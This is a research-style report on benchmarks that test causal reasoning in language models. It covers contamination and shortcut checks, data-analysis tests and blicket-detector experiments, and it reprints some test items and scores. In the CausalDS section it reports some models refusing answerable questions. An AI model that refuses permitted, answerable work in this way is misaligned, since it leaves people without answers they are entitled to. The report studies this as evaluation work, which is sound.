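| Economics and finance | Recall or guess a published finding | 60.6% (Qwen3-32B) | 2025 | None |
| The Illusion of What If | Explain an imagined change | 52.3 out of 100 (Qwen3-Max) | 2026 | None directly |

The what-if questions overlap with the middle reading because the model has to decide which causes matter, but they include no data and have no correct answer to check. None of the six tests gives direct evidence about the middle or strong reading.

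By 31 December 2025, commercial models had achieved strong results on CounterBench and Corr2Cause, though only with prompts that laid out the method. On the full CLadder set, the best results published by then were Qwen3-32B's 84.2% alone and 89.4% after debate. GPT-5.2's 91.7% came from a later test, so it shows what a 2025 model could do but wasn't available as evidence by the end of that year.

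## Checking that a high score is not memory or a shortcut

A model can pass a causal test without reasoning about causes. Contamination means that its training data included the test questions or close copies of them, so it may remember the answers. A shortcut is a surface pattern, such as the order of two numbers, that gives the right answer without the reasoning the testers wanted to measure. Five checks help to rule these out:

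| Check | Points to memory or a shortcut | Points to reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for contamination | The model can fill in parts of the test that nobody showed it | It cannot, or the test is newer than the model |
| 2. Change names and numbers | The score falls | The score holds |
| 3. Remove information the answer depends on | The score barely changes | The score falls to what a sensible guesser would get, or the model replies that it cannot tell |
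| 4. Train a simple classifier on surface features | It does about as well as the language model | It does much worse on the same questions |
| 5. Try a sister test | The score falls to chance | The score holds |

### Searching for contamination

The most direct way to check whether a model has memorized a test is to search its training data, but most developers of commercial models keep theirs private. Outsiders can instead give the model part of the test and ask for the rest. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to six causal graphs from BNLearn, a public collection that researchers often use to test causal discovery. Given only a graph's name, the model listed all the variables without a mistake for three of the six graphs. It must have memorized those lists, because nobody could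 deduce them from a name.

The model drew every arrow correctly in the three smallest graphs when it was given the variables but none of the arrows. This is weaker evidence of memory, because anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer could work out some arrows from the variable names.

The researchers also collected four graphs from newer studies. The model could not list any of the variables in these graphs when given their names. On one of the graphs, about Alzheimer's disease, a method based on a language model scored an F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.93 on Asia, an old BNLearn graph of similar size. Memory probably explains part of the gap, but the Alzheimer's graph is also harder. Its creators consulted five experts, who disagreed a good deal, and kept the arrows that at least two of them supported.

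GPT-4 had memorised part of the collection of cause-effect pairs and could have answered many of the others from general knowledge. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) assesses these two possibilities separately. After reviewers raised the possibility of leakage, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each test description from 0 to 10 for how easily a model could recognise the test, and again for how much of the graph it could infer from the description. They treat the ratings as informed opinion, not measurement.

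Another approach is to write questions from texts that are newer than the model's training data. Chi and colleagues built CausalProbe-2024 from texts published after 1 January 2024, which was after the training data of every model they tested ended. The models did worse on it than on older tests in the same format. Chi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the newness of the texts, and conclude that the models can only retrieve causal knowledge. But the new questions may also be harder, or depend on facts that nobody could have inferred. The test is also no longer fresh for a model whose training data extend past the test's release.

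CLadder's generated questions have been public since 2023, and more than 20 other evaluations have used its data, according to an October 2026 audit by Clarke and colleagues. The rise in scores since 2023 could therefore reflect more exposure to copies of the test as well as better reasoning. The audit also cites a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text unprompted, which suggests exposure but does not prove it. Clarke and colleagues generated new questions with CLadder's program, which prevents a model from recalling particular answers, but a model could still use patterns it learned from the old questions.

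### Changing names, numbers and order

If a model relies on facts about familiar things, invented names should lower its score. On CLadder they make almost no difference. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on questions with nonsense words and 95.2% on questions that contradict common sense. This makes it unlikely that the model was recalling causal facts, but changing the names would not remove a pattern in the numbers that the model could use as a shortcut.

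Invented names can also lower a model's score if they include familiar words. *Do LLMs Have the Generalization Ability in Conducting Causal Inference?* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on random causal graphs whose variables had names such as "thepxexqaac". The models did worse when the names included familiar words, as in "decrease of ybihxaac virus", even though the virus was made up. A tester who wants to exclude background knowledge should therefore use names with no familiar parts.

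*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) automates a more demanding version of this check. The system turns a question into code, alters the code, runs it to get the new answer and puts the altered problem back into English. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most models lost about 10 points when only the numbers changed. On CLadder, the researchers added a sentence that replaced one of the stated probabilities. Accuracy fell by about 20%, even for the best model in each of the three families they tested.

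The altered CLadder questions need an extra step, so models might have scored lower because the questions were harder, not because they had memorized the originals. Xu and colleagues tested this explanation on the mathematics problems. Models did worse on heavily altered problems with three steps than on original problems with seven, which suggests that length alone did not cause the drop. They don't report a similar comparison for CLadder, where models also had to answer "yes" or "no" without writing down any working.

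A model can also score well by assuming that the event mentioned first is the cause. *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested for this shortcut with stories that tell a chain of causes either forwards or backwards. One backward story starts with a charity fundraiser, then says that a wine tasting made it possible and that an art exhibition led to the wine tasting. GPT-4o did very well on forward stories and much worse on backward ones, because it often took the event mentioned first to be the cause.

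GPT-4o also tended to ignore a story that contradicted its general knowledge. With stories made from real sentences, accuracy was 90.9% when the story agreed with that knowledge and 52.1% when it conflicted. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the conflicting stories only to 57.6%. It rose to 93.2% when the researchers had the model write out the story's whole causal graph and used a program to read the answer off the graph. The model could therefore find the causes, but often failed to do so when asked about them directly. The study covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Llama model, so it is better evidence about the start of 2025 than about the reasoning models on sale at the end of that year.

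### How a shortcut can answer a causal question

Xu and colleagues reprint a CLadder question about a couple and their alarm clock. Whether the husband sets the alarm affects whether the wife does, and both affect whether it rings. The chance of ringing is:

| | Wife doesn't set it | Wife sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband doesn't set it | 8% | 54% |
| Husband sets it | 41% | 86% |

The wife sets the alarm 74% of the time if the husband doesn't, and 24% of the time if he does. The overall chances of ringing are

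husband doesn't set it: 0.26 × 0.08 + 0.74 × 0.54 = 0.42

husband sets it: 0.76 × 0.41 + 0.24 × 0.86 = 0.52.

Suppose a question gives only these two totals and asks whether the alarm would be more likely to ring if the husband set it. Comparing 42% with 52% gives the correct answer, "yes". The comparison is also valid, because nothing in this graph affects both the husband's choice and the alarm, so it is a shortcut only if the model makes it without using the graph.

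Now suppose that the wife decides first, and the husband usually leaves the clock alone if she has set it. This makes her choice a confounder. Suppose also that she has set the alarm in 90% of the cases where he doesn't, and in 10% of the cases where he does. The table stays the same, but the totals become

husband doesn't set it: 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.54 = 0.494

husband sets it: 0.90 × 0.41 + 0.10 × 0.86 = 0.455.

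The correct answer is "yes", because the husband's action raises the alarm's chance of ringing by 33 percentage points if the wife hasn't set it and by 32 points if she has. Comparing the totals now gives the wrong answer, "no".

If the arrow ran from husband to wife, as in the original question, the same new figures would make "no" the correct answer, because the husband setting the alarm would make his wife much less likely to set it. The answer depends on the arrow's direction as well as the figures, so only a test with cases like this can show whether a model uses the graph.

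CLadder appears to have very few questions that a shortcut would get wrong. Clarke and colleagues plotted its questions about the average effect of an intervention by the first two probabilities in each. Those two numbers, together with whether the question asked about an increase or a decrease, gave the right answer almost every time. The same was true of questions about the effect on people who had received a treatment. Some of the questions contained as many as seven probabilities, so a model could ignore five of them and still almost always answer correctly.

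### Removing needed information

Clarke and colleagues then removed the sentences that describe the causal graph and the background conditions. Across five leading models, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In a harsher version, they removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers argue that a model doing formal causal reasoning should have dropped to 50%, so these models were using shortcuts.

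That baseline is too low, because some of the missing information is easy to guess. Suppose a question asks whether the second of two probabilities is higher than the first, but the first has been removed. If the second is 30%, and the first is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, "no" is right 70% of the time. Averaged over all possible values of the second probability, picking the more likely answer is right 75% of the time.

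A model given no numbers can still use common sense, such as the fact that setting an alarm usually makes it ring. CLadder's collider questions don't need numbers, because the answer depends only on whether the wording is "affect" or "not affect". A model can also guess the graph from phrases such as "for husbands that set the alarm, the probability of alarm set by wife", which hint at the direction of the arrow.

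The small drop could therefore come from a model that uses the graph when it has one and guesses sensibly when it doesn't. The ablation still shows that a model can score high on CLadder without the graph. It would be more informative if it allowed "cannot tell" as an answer, which a model that reasons well should then choose.

Li and colleagues, who used a similar check to filter METER's questions, caution that it cannot guarantee that no contamination remains.

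In the audit, Clarke and colleagues also removed single words from questions and gave each version to GPT-5.2 100 times. For one question that the model had always answered correctly, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made it answer wrongly almost every time. On a nearly identical question with different variables, its accuracy was only 8% before any words were removed. A system that reliably worked through the probabilities would not behave like this. However, the researchers appear to have run this experiment with the reasoning setting off, and turning it on raised GPT-5.2's overall score by 15 points.

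### Training a simple classifier

A random forest is a program that sorts items by combining the votes of many small decision trees. Clarke and colleagues trained one on surface features of CLadder questions, such as their length, whether they contain words like "increase" or "instead of", and the first, second and last probabilities they give. It had no access to the causal graph, yet it answered 87% of questions correctly.

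The best scores published by the end of 2025, Qwen3-32B's 84.2% alone and 89.4% after debate, look impressive compared with random guessing but are close to the forest's score. The comparison with the forest is slightly unfair to Qwen3-32B, because the forest had trained on CLadder questions and the language model may not have.

Language models can learn the patterns as well. The team tested four open models that had probably never seen CLadder. They initially scored between 52.1% and 63.9%. All four exceeded 80% after training on 2,000 CLadder questions and 94% after 16,000. The largest had about 10 times as many parameters as the smallest, but all improved at about the same rate. The researchers take this as a sign that the models were learning surface features.

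Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier audit by another group rated CLadder among the tests least open to such shortcuts. A single search that finds no patterns is therefore not enough to show that a test is free of them.

The results for separate types of question help to show what the commercial models were doing:

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
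|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Effect on those treated | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Collider | 100.0% | 58.6% | 94.5% |
| Effect that bypasses an intermediate variable | 81.2% | 86.8% | 89.6% |
| Counterfactual with exact rules | 48.6% | 88.9% | 94.0% |
| All questions | 86.8% | 91.7% | 94.7% |

GPT-5.2 did worst on collider questions, where CLadder's pattern predicts every answer. If it had mainly learned the benchmark's patterns, it should have done best on them. On the 960 counterfactual questions that use exact rules instead of probabilities, GPT-5.2 got 88.9% right, while the forest did no better than chance. These questions account for about four of the five points by which GPT-5.2 beat the forest overall.

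Clarke and colleagues consider exposure to CLadder data the most likely explanation for high scores, but the breakdown by question type fits a mixture of explanations better. On questions about average effects, a high score is almost no evidence of reasoning, because a shortcut gives the same answers as correct reasoning. On counterfactuals with exact rules, a high score is fair evidence for the weak reading of the forecast, which requires only correct conclusions from stated assumptions. It is not conclusive, because a language model might use patterns that the forest's features did not capture.

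### Trying a sister test

A sister test measures the same skill with questions from another source. CounterBench is a natural sister test for CLadder. The leading models score about 50% on it, which is the audit's evidence that success on CLadder does not generalise.

Some of the audit's other results make that conclusion less certain. The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, and the four open models scored between 59.2% and 71.5% after training on 4,000 CLadder questions, so patterns learned from CLadder help on CounterBench. If GPT-5.5 owed its CLadder score to the same patterns, it should have beaten chance on CounterBench too. Clarke and colleagues infer that the leading models did not rely on the features the forest used.

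The prompt may explain more of a high score. Chen and colleagues found that a step-by-step prompt designed for CLadder raised GPT-4o's score on CounterBench from about chance to 75.8%. Their own prompt raised it to 89.4%, and also raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 on CLadder's counterfactual questions from 64.2% to 79.0%. Each prompt therefore worked on a test it was not designed for, which would be surprising if the models had learned only the patterns in one generator's questions. However, the prompts supplied the method, and the models only had to follow it.

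A model can also score 50% by always giving the same answer, so a tester should count the "yes" answers before deciding that it was guessing. The forest's result also means that a CounterBench score has to exceed 79%, not just 50%, before it is evidence of more than surface patterns. Of GPT-4o's scores of 75.8% and 89.4%, only the second is high enough.

### Undoing a change

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check called double counterfactual consistency, which needs no answer key. The model answers a question, changes one of the question's assumptions and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match. In the alarm question, the model might raise the 8% to 25% and then change it back.

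The check measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake twice will pass. A model can also pass by copying its first answer, which is still in its context when it writes the third. Lin and colleagues found that this became a risk when they rewarded models for consistency during training. They suggest running the three steps separately where it matters, giving each step only the previous step's answer.

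This check has been tested on small open models using mathematics and programming problems. On the school mathematics problems, most models were right more often than they were consistent, which may mean that they had memorised some answers. When models failed the check, it was often because they had not reversed the change correctly. Nobody has yet reported results for this check on a causal test such as CLadder, so for now testers can use it, but it provides no evidence about the forecast.

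### Training on causal problems

If language models can only pick up shortcuts, training them on causal problems should not help them with new graphs or different types of question. Lu, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (December 2025). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on random causal graphs with 10 variables. One method was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning and earns a reward mainly for a correct final answer. The other was supervised training, in which it learns to produce the answer directly.

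The design fixes several weaknesses in CLadder. The test graphs came with probabilities that the models had not seen in training. Each answer had to be a probability correct to within 0.01, which is much harder to guess than "yes" or "no". The main analysis also left out questions in which the observation or intervention made no measurable difference to the answer, since a model could get those right while ignoring the observation or intervention.

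On questions about association and intervention, reinforcement learning worked better than supervised training for the two larger models. It also worked better when the test questions came from a different level of Pearl's hierarchy than the training questions. The trained models made fewer errors of principle, such as treating an intervention as an observation, and tended to do the sums a few variables at a time instead of in one long formula. Learning a surface pattern would not easily explain this, although the same program generated the training and test questions.

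The gains had limits. The smallest model rarely reasoned correctly before training, and afterwards it mostly gave answers without working. When the researchers trained and tested models on counterfactual questions, reinforcement learning did worse than supervised training at every model size. The models did not try the first step in calculating a counterfactual, which is to infer the hidden background conditions, and hints about the method made little difference. The study therefore supports the weak reading for associations and interventions, but not for numerical counterfactuals on graphs of this size. All three models were much weaker than the best commercial systems of 2025, so their failures don't show that those systems would have failed too.

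## Testing causal conclusions drawn from data

Written questions usually supply the numbers and often the causal graph. An analyst with a dataset has to choose a method, state the assumptions that make it valid, calculate the effect, and decline to answer if the data are insufficient. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) splits this work into identification, which means deciding whether the effect can be determined from the data and under what assumptions, and estimation, which means calculating it. The middle reading of the forecast requires both.

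### A familiar method that fails

Suppose a lottery gives a vitamin supplement to 1,000 of a town's 2,000 residents. At the end of the winter, the local clinic gives an analyst the records of everyone who visited and asks whether the supplement prevents infections.

| | Visited the clinic | Had an infection |
|---|---|---|
| Supplement | 580 | 180 (31%) |
| No supplement | 240 | 160 (67%) |

The lottery makes this look like a randomised trial, where the usual method is to compare the two rates. The difference is 36 percentage points, about ten times its standard error, so the supplement seems to work very well.

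But the records leave out everyone who stayed at home. Infections send people to the clinic, and so does the supplement, because it upsets some people's stomachs. A clinic visit is therefore a collider. Suppose the supplement does nothing, and each group had 200 infections. The clinic would still have exactly the same records if people visited at these rates:

| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
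| Supplement | 180 of 200 (90%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| No supplement | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

The 400 uninfected visitors in the supplement group make its infection rate look low. An analyst who knew the four visiting rates could correct for this by dividing each count by its rate (180 / 0.9 = 200, and so on), which gives an infection rate of 20% in both groups.

If the analyst doesn't know those rates, the same records are also consistent with a supplement that works. Perhaps 400 people who didn't take the supplement had infections, but only 160 of them went to the clinic. The supplement would then have cut infections from 40% to 20%. Even if the analyst knows that each group had 1,000 people, the infection rate could be anywhere from 18% to 60% with the supplement and from 16% to 92% without it, so the effect could be anything from a 74-percentage-point reduction to a 44-point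 increase. More records of the same kind would not help, and neither would adjusting for age. The analyst should reply that the clinic's records are not enough to answer the question.

Comparing two rates takes only simple arithmetic, but it is hard to notice when the way people came to be in the dataset makes the comparison invalid.

### Choosing a method for a real study

*CauSciBench*, by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, tests whether AI models can carry out a whole causal analysis. The benchmark, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has more than 300 questions from published studies, textbook examples and invented scenarios. With each question, the model gets a dataset and a description of the variables. It has to choose the method and variables, write the code and interpret the result.

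One question asks how education affects earnings, using a 1993 study of young American men by the economist David Card. A simple comparison could mislead, since ability may increase both education and wages. The study's solution is an instrumental variable, something that changes the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. Here it is whether a man's county had a four-year college. Suppose, with invented numbers, that men in such counties had 0.5 more years of education on average, and that the logarithm of their wages was 0.066 higher. The estimated effect of a year of education would be

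0.066 / 0.5 = 0.132,

or about 14% higher wages. This matches the study's published estimate. The method fails if colleges tend to be in places with better-paid jobs, so the analyst also has to account for differences such as living in a metropolitan area.

Acharya and colleagues count an estimate as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value. For Card's study, that means between 0.125 and 0.139. The study's own standard error is 0.049, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.23. A reasonable analysis with slightly different controls could easily be marked wrong. The separate scores for the choice of method and variables are more informative. On the real studies, OpenAI's models scored:

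| Model | Method (F1) | Treatment variable | Outcome variable | Control variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.9 | 83.9% | 92.6% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.5 | 77.7% | 95.0% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0 | 78.7% | 94.8% | 55.3% |
| o3 | 64.6 | 83.0% | 94.7% | 51.9% |

The models usually knew what the question was about, but they often chose the wrong method or controls. GPT-5-mini's average method score was 54 on real studies and 82 on both the textbook and the invented questions. Memory of textbook examples cannot explain that gap, because the model scored just as well on the invented questions. Acharya and colleagues attribute the gap to the real studies' messier data, larger number of variables and more complicated designs.

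The models most often fell back on ordinary least squares, which fits a straight-line relationship and adjusts only for variables in the dataset. In Card's study, this method would leave the effect of unmeasured ability in the estimate. Calculation also caused failures. When prompted to reason at length, o3 wrote code that ran to completion less than half the time.

Sawarni and colleagues found a similar pattern in a newer model, GPT-5.3. On 174 questions from published papers and textbooks, it named the right type of design in 81.0% of cases but got every part of the design right in only 37.9%. The lower figure understates how well the model did, because in 28 of the 108 failures it gave the effect the wrong technical name in a study that compares people just above and just below a cutoff. Its estimates fell within the reference study's 95% confidence interval 83.3% of the time.

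Other failures were more serious. In 42 cases, GPT-5.3 left out controls that the design needed. In 24 cases, it mistook an observational study for a randomised trial and adjusted for nothing, apparently because the question contained the word "assignment". All 24 used data about home visits to infants, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to 24 separate ones. The mistake resembles the one in the clinic example, where the lottery makes a method look suitable but the rest of the evidence rules it out.

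### Designing a study before there are data

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives models a description of a real policy and asks them to design a study of its effects. The benchmark, released in March 2026, draws on 744 published studies. Models get no dataset or causal graph and must propose a method, variables, comparison groups and assumptions. A grader then compares the proposal with the design in the published study.

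The most common design among the test papers is difference-in-differences. Suppose a region cuts taxes and its output rises from 100 to 110, while output in a similar region without a tax cut rises from 80 to 86. The estimated effect is

(110 − 100) − (86 − 80) = 4.

The method is valid only if output in both regions would have risen by the same amount without the tax cut. A model that recommends it should therefore also explain why that assumption is plausible and how to check it.

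To limit how much the models could rely on memory, Shi and colleagues based their main results on 74 papers published in 2025. This only partly helps, because economists often circulate drafts years before publication. Among models without extra software, GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score, 0.578 out of 1, and scored 0.493 for its choice of method. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest for method, at 0.541. A program that always recommended difference-in-differences would have been right 57% of the time, because 42 of the 74 papers used it. This is a rough comparison because the grading allows partial credit, but it suggests that the models were not good at matching methods to policies.

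GPT-5.1's overall score rose to 0.665 when a system split the work among cooperating agents that developed a theory, chose a method, ran code on simulated data and criticised the result. The score measures agreement with one published design, so a model could lose points for proposing a different but equally valid study. It also doesn't measure whether the model could have calculated the effect.

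### Finding a problem without a hint

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CausalPitfalls, which tests whether models avoid common statistical mistakes. It has 75 questions and 75 simulated datasets covering 15 challenges, including Simpson's paradox (the reversal in the kidney-stone data) and selection bias (as in the clinic example).

The researchers tested each model in two ways. In direct prompting, the model read the raw data and answered. In code-assisted prompting, it wrote a program to analyse the data and then interpreted the output. GPT-4o graded the answers using a detailed marking scheme. On a sample of 150 answers, its marks differed from those of three doctoral students in statistics by an average of 11% of the available points.

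| Model | Direct | With code |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 29.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 17.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.7% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 12.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.4% | 7.7% |

These percentages are shares of the available points, not of correct conclusions. Code helped the stronger models most with confounding and selection bias, where GPT-4.1's score rose from 17.3% to 47.1%. Some small models did worse with code because their programs often failed to run.

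Each challenge has five versions of its question, each with fewer hints than the last. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it. The hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. Across all challenges, o4-mini's direct score fell from 60.7% on the easiest versions to 17.8% on the hardest, and its score with code fell from 56.7% to 32.8%. Much of this drop probably occurs because recognising which method the data require is harder than applying one that the question names. Some of it may occur because the easiest version also tells the model what to report, such as 95% confidence intervals.

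In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues changed only the brand name of a drink in a simulated health dataset. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that "HealthPlus" was beneficial and "UltraSugar" harmful, regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. All three models were right in two of the four combinations of name and data, no better than chance.

The researchers also gave models real figures on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether the figures showed bias against women. All the models they tested attributed the difference in success rates either to bias or to Simpson's paradox. A careful analysis supports neither conclusion, since the differences within each discipline could be due to chance. Knowledge of Simpson's paradox led some models to apply it wrongly in this case.

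### Declining to answer

*CausalDS* (Leban and Sun, 2026) directly tests whether a model recognises that an effect cannot be identified. The benchmark, first released in July 2026, contains 953 computer-generated scenes. Each has a story, a dataset and a hidden structural causal model, which supplies the true answers. An agent reads the story, analyses the data with code and submits its answer. In harder versions, several noisy measurements replace some of the variables.

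In one scene, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation erodes the soil. Irrigation and erosion also depend on how easily water soaks into the ground, which nobody has measured. Under the benchmark's rules, the average effect of irrigation on erosion is not identifiable, so an agent should decline to estimate it.

The graph has the same shape as the one in Card's study, with the subsidy in place of the nearby college, yet the CauSciBench answer key gives a number. Both answer keys are defensible. Researchers can use an instrumental variable to estimate the effect on people whose behaviour it changes, such as farmers who irrigate because of the subsidy, provided it doesn't push anyone in the opposite direction. The CausalDS question is about all farmers, and answering it would require a further assumption, such as that irrigation erodes every field equally. A fair test of abstention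 therefore has to specify which effect to estimate and what the model may assume.

CausalDS also penalises needless caution. An explicit refusal is the only correct answer when an effect is not identifiable, but a refusal counts as a failure when the effect is identifiable.

In the first version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.8 came top of six models on a 100-task exam, with a CausalDS score of 0.278 and a pass rate of 82.4%. The two figures are compatible because the score measures error, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. The pass rate covers only answers that are simply right or wrong, including decisions to decline. The score also counts errors in numerical estimates and in tasks such as drawing the causal graph. The published figures imply roughly this calculation:

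(34 × 0.176 + 38 × 0.566 + 27 × 0) / 99 = 0.278.

Here 0.176 is the failure rate on 34 right-or-wrong answers, 0.566 is the combined error on 38 numerical answers, and 0 is the median error on 27 graph and variable-selection tasks. The numerical answers account for nearly four fifths of the total. GPT-5.5 had the same pass rate but a numerical error of 1.324, so its overall score was 0.561, about twice as bad.

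Overconfidence accounts for some of the numerical error. Depending on the model, the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 20% to 71% of the time, although each model had at most seven such questions. CausalDS penalizes a 95% interval by its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value. If the true effect is 1.0, an interval from 0.2 to 1.2 has a penalty of 1.0, while the narrower interval from 0.2 to 0.8 has a penalty of 0.6 + 40 × 0.2 = 8.6. CausalDS then rescales the penalties to compare tasks.

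A later version of the paper tests twelve models and reports refusals separately. On the original exam, most models correctly answered nearly all the right-or-wrong questions that had identifiable answers, but several declined only about half of the questions that didn't. GPT-6 Astra declined almost exactly when it should have. Misreading the stories probably doesn't explain the other models' failures, because the twelve models reproduced the causal graph perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts. Those other models could describe the graph and calculate an effect, but often failed to see that the graph ruled the calculation out. On a harder exam, some models made the opposite mistake and refused answerable questions. GPT-5.5 did this more often than it answered unanswerable ones.

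### Which results concern 2025

| Test | Result | Model available by end of 2025? | Separate score for declining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPitfalls | 43.0% of points (o4-mini with code) | Yes | No |
| CauSciBench | Method F1 of 64.6 on real studies (o3) | Yes | No |
| InterveneBench | 0.578 out of 1 (GPT-5.1) | Yes | No |
| CausalReasoningBenchmark | 37.9% of designs fully correct (GPT-5.3) | No | No |
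| CausalDS | 82.4% pass rate, error score of 0.278 (Claude Opus 4.8) | No | Yes |

CausalPitfalls and an early workshop version of CauSciBench had appeared by the end of 2025. The results for 2025 models count against the middle reading, because even good models often chose the wrong method when the data were real or the question gave no hint. But none of the five tests includes a score for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, the leading models at the end of the year. The evidence about declining to answer is also indirect. Several 2026 models answered questions they should have refused, so their predecessors probably did too.

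A tester could check the older models with two versions of the clinic example. The correct answer would be that the supplement has no effect if the example includes the four visiting rates, and that the records are not enough to tell if it leaves them out. Using both versions would catch models that always calculate an answer as well as models that always decline to give one.

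## Testing whether a system can find causes by experiment

In the tests described so far, somebody else had collected the evidence. The strong reading of the forecast requires an AI system to gather its own evidence by experiment. This is the hardest kind of test, because a mistake in choosing an experiment, reading the result or acting on it can spoil the rest. Most such tests use simulations, because the people who build a simulation know the true causes and can calculate the outcome of any experiment.

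### A machine with a hidden rule

The simplest test comes from developmental psychology. A blicket detector is a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Under an OR rule, any one blicket turns it on, while under an AND rule it lights up only when all the blickets are on it at once. The player tries combinations and then says which objects are blickets.

With four objects, there are 16 possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, which makes 32 hypotheses. Testing one object alone leaves 10 hypotheses if the machine lights up and 22 if it stays dark. Testing two objects together leaves 16 either way, so it is the better first move. Testing objects one at a time reveals an OR rule quickly, but under an AND rule with two blickets, no single object lights up the machine.

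According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), the early language models GPT-3 and Google's PaLM could not work out the causal structure even when someone else ran the tests and they were given a record of the observations. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues let newer models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, run their own tests in a text version of the game. Each model could make up to 32 moves. All of them did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse with AND rules than with OR rules. A simple program that always made the most informative move solved every game.

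A game with eight objects starts with 512 hypotheses. In AND games of this size, DeepSeek-R1 stopped with an average of about 65 hypotheses left, and GPT-4o with about 40. A player that moved at random ended with about 64, although it used all 32 moves and the models could stop early. DeepSeek-R1 was much better at interpreting evidence than at collecting it, since it answered almost perfectly when the researchers gave it the informative program's results. The other models improved with those results but still made mistakes.

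DeepSeek-R1 made one of its errors by leaving out an experiment. It added objects 1 to 7 one at a time, and the machine lit up only when it added object 7. Removing object 7 turned the light off, and putting it back turned the light on again. DeepSeek-R1 concluded that object 7 was the only blicket, but the machine needed objects 5 and 7 together. The observations fit both explanations, and testing object 7 alone would have shown which was right.

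Human adults, like most of the models, leaned towards OR rules even when the evidence pointed to an AND rule, while four-year-olds usually accepted the AND rule. The models also tried fewer combinations when the rule was OR. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) found that children took about as many actions in both cases, averaging 12.45 with AND machines and 12.39 with OR machines. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that models pick up the adult preference for OR from text that adults wrote. They largely removed it by having the model list many hypotheses first, then choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible.

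Later reasoning models did better. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave the four-object game to six models and to adults aged 22 to 35. A player succeeded by naming both the right objects and the right rule:

| Player | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
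| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally remain below the best human players on AND rules, but they chose those players for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and in the AND games it solved, it needed slightly fewer tests (10.4 against 11.2). The 24 games were six set-ups played four times each, so they are weaker evidence than 24 separate games would be.

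### Using the results

An agent can run experiments without learning anything from them. A tester can detect this by scrambling the results. In the blicket study, one group of adults proposed their own tests but saw the outcomes of another person's tests. Under the AND rule, 12% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who saw their own results. The difference suggests that people were relying on the results they saw.

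Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, applied the same idea to AI agents that choose the next laboratory experiment, for example which gene to disturb. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o mini and three small open models on five sets of gene data and three sets of molecular data. When the researchers shuffled the outcomes at random, the agents' choices did not change. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) states that an agent passes this test only if its choices do change. Standard statistical programs, which weigh promising options against uncertain ones, consistently chose better experiments than the agents did.

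The models may have picked genes and molecules from background knowledge without using the experimental results. That would show causal knowledge at best. The finding is a reason to doubt that an agent learns from its experiments when it succeeds in a field it has read about. However, the study did not include the leading reasoning models of late 2025, and GPT-5's record with the blicket machine is hard to explain unless it used its results.

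### Altered laws of physics

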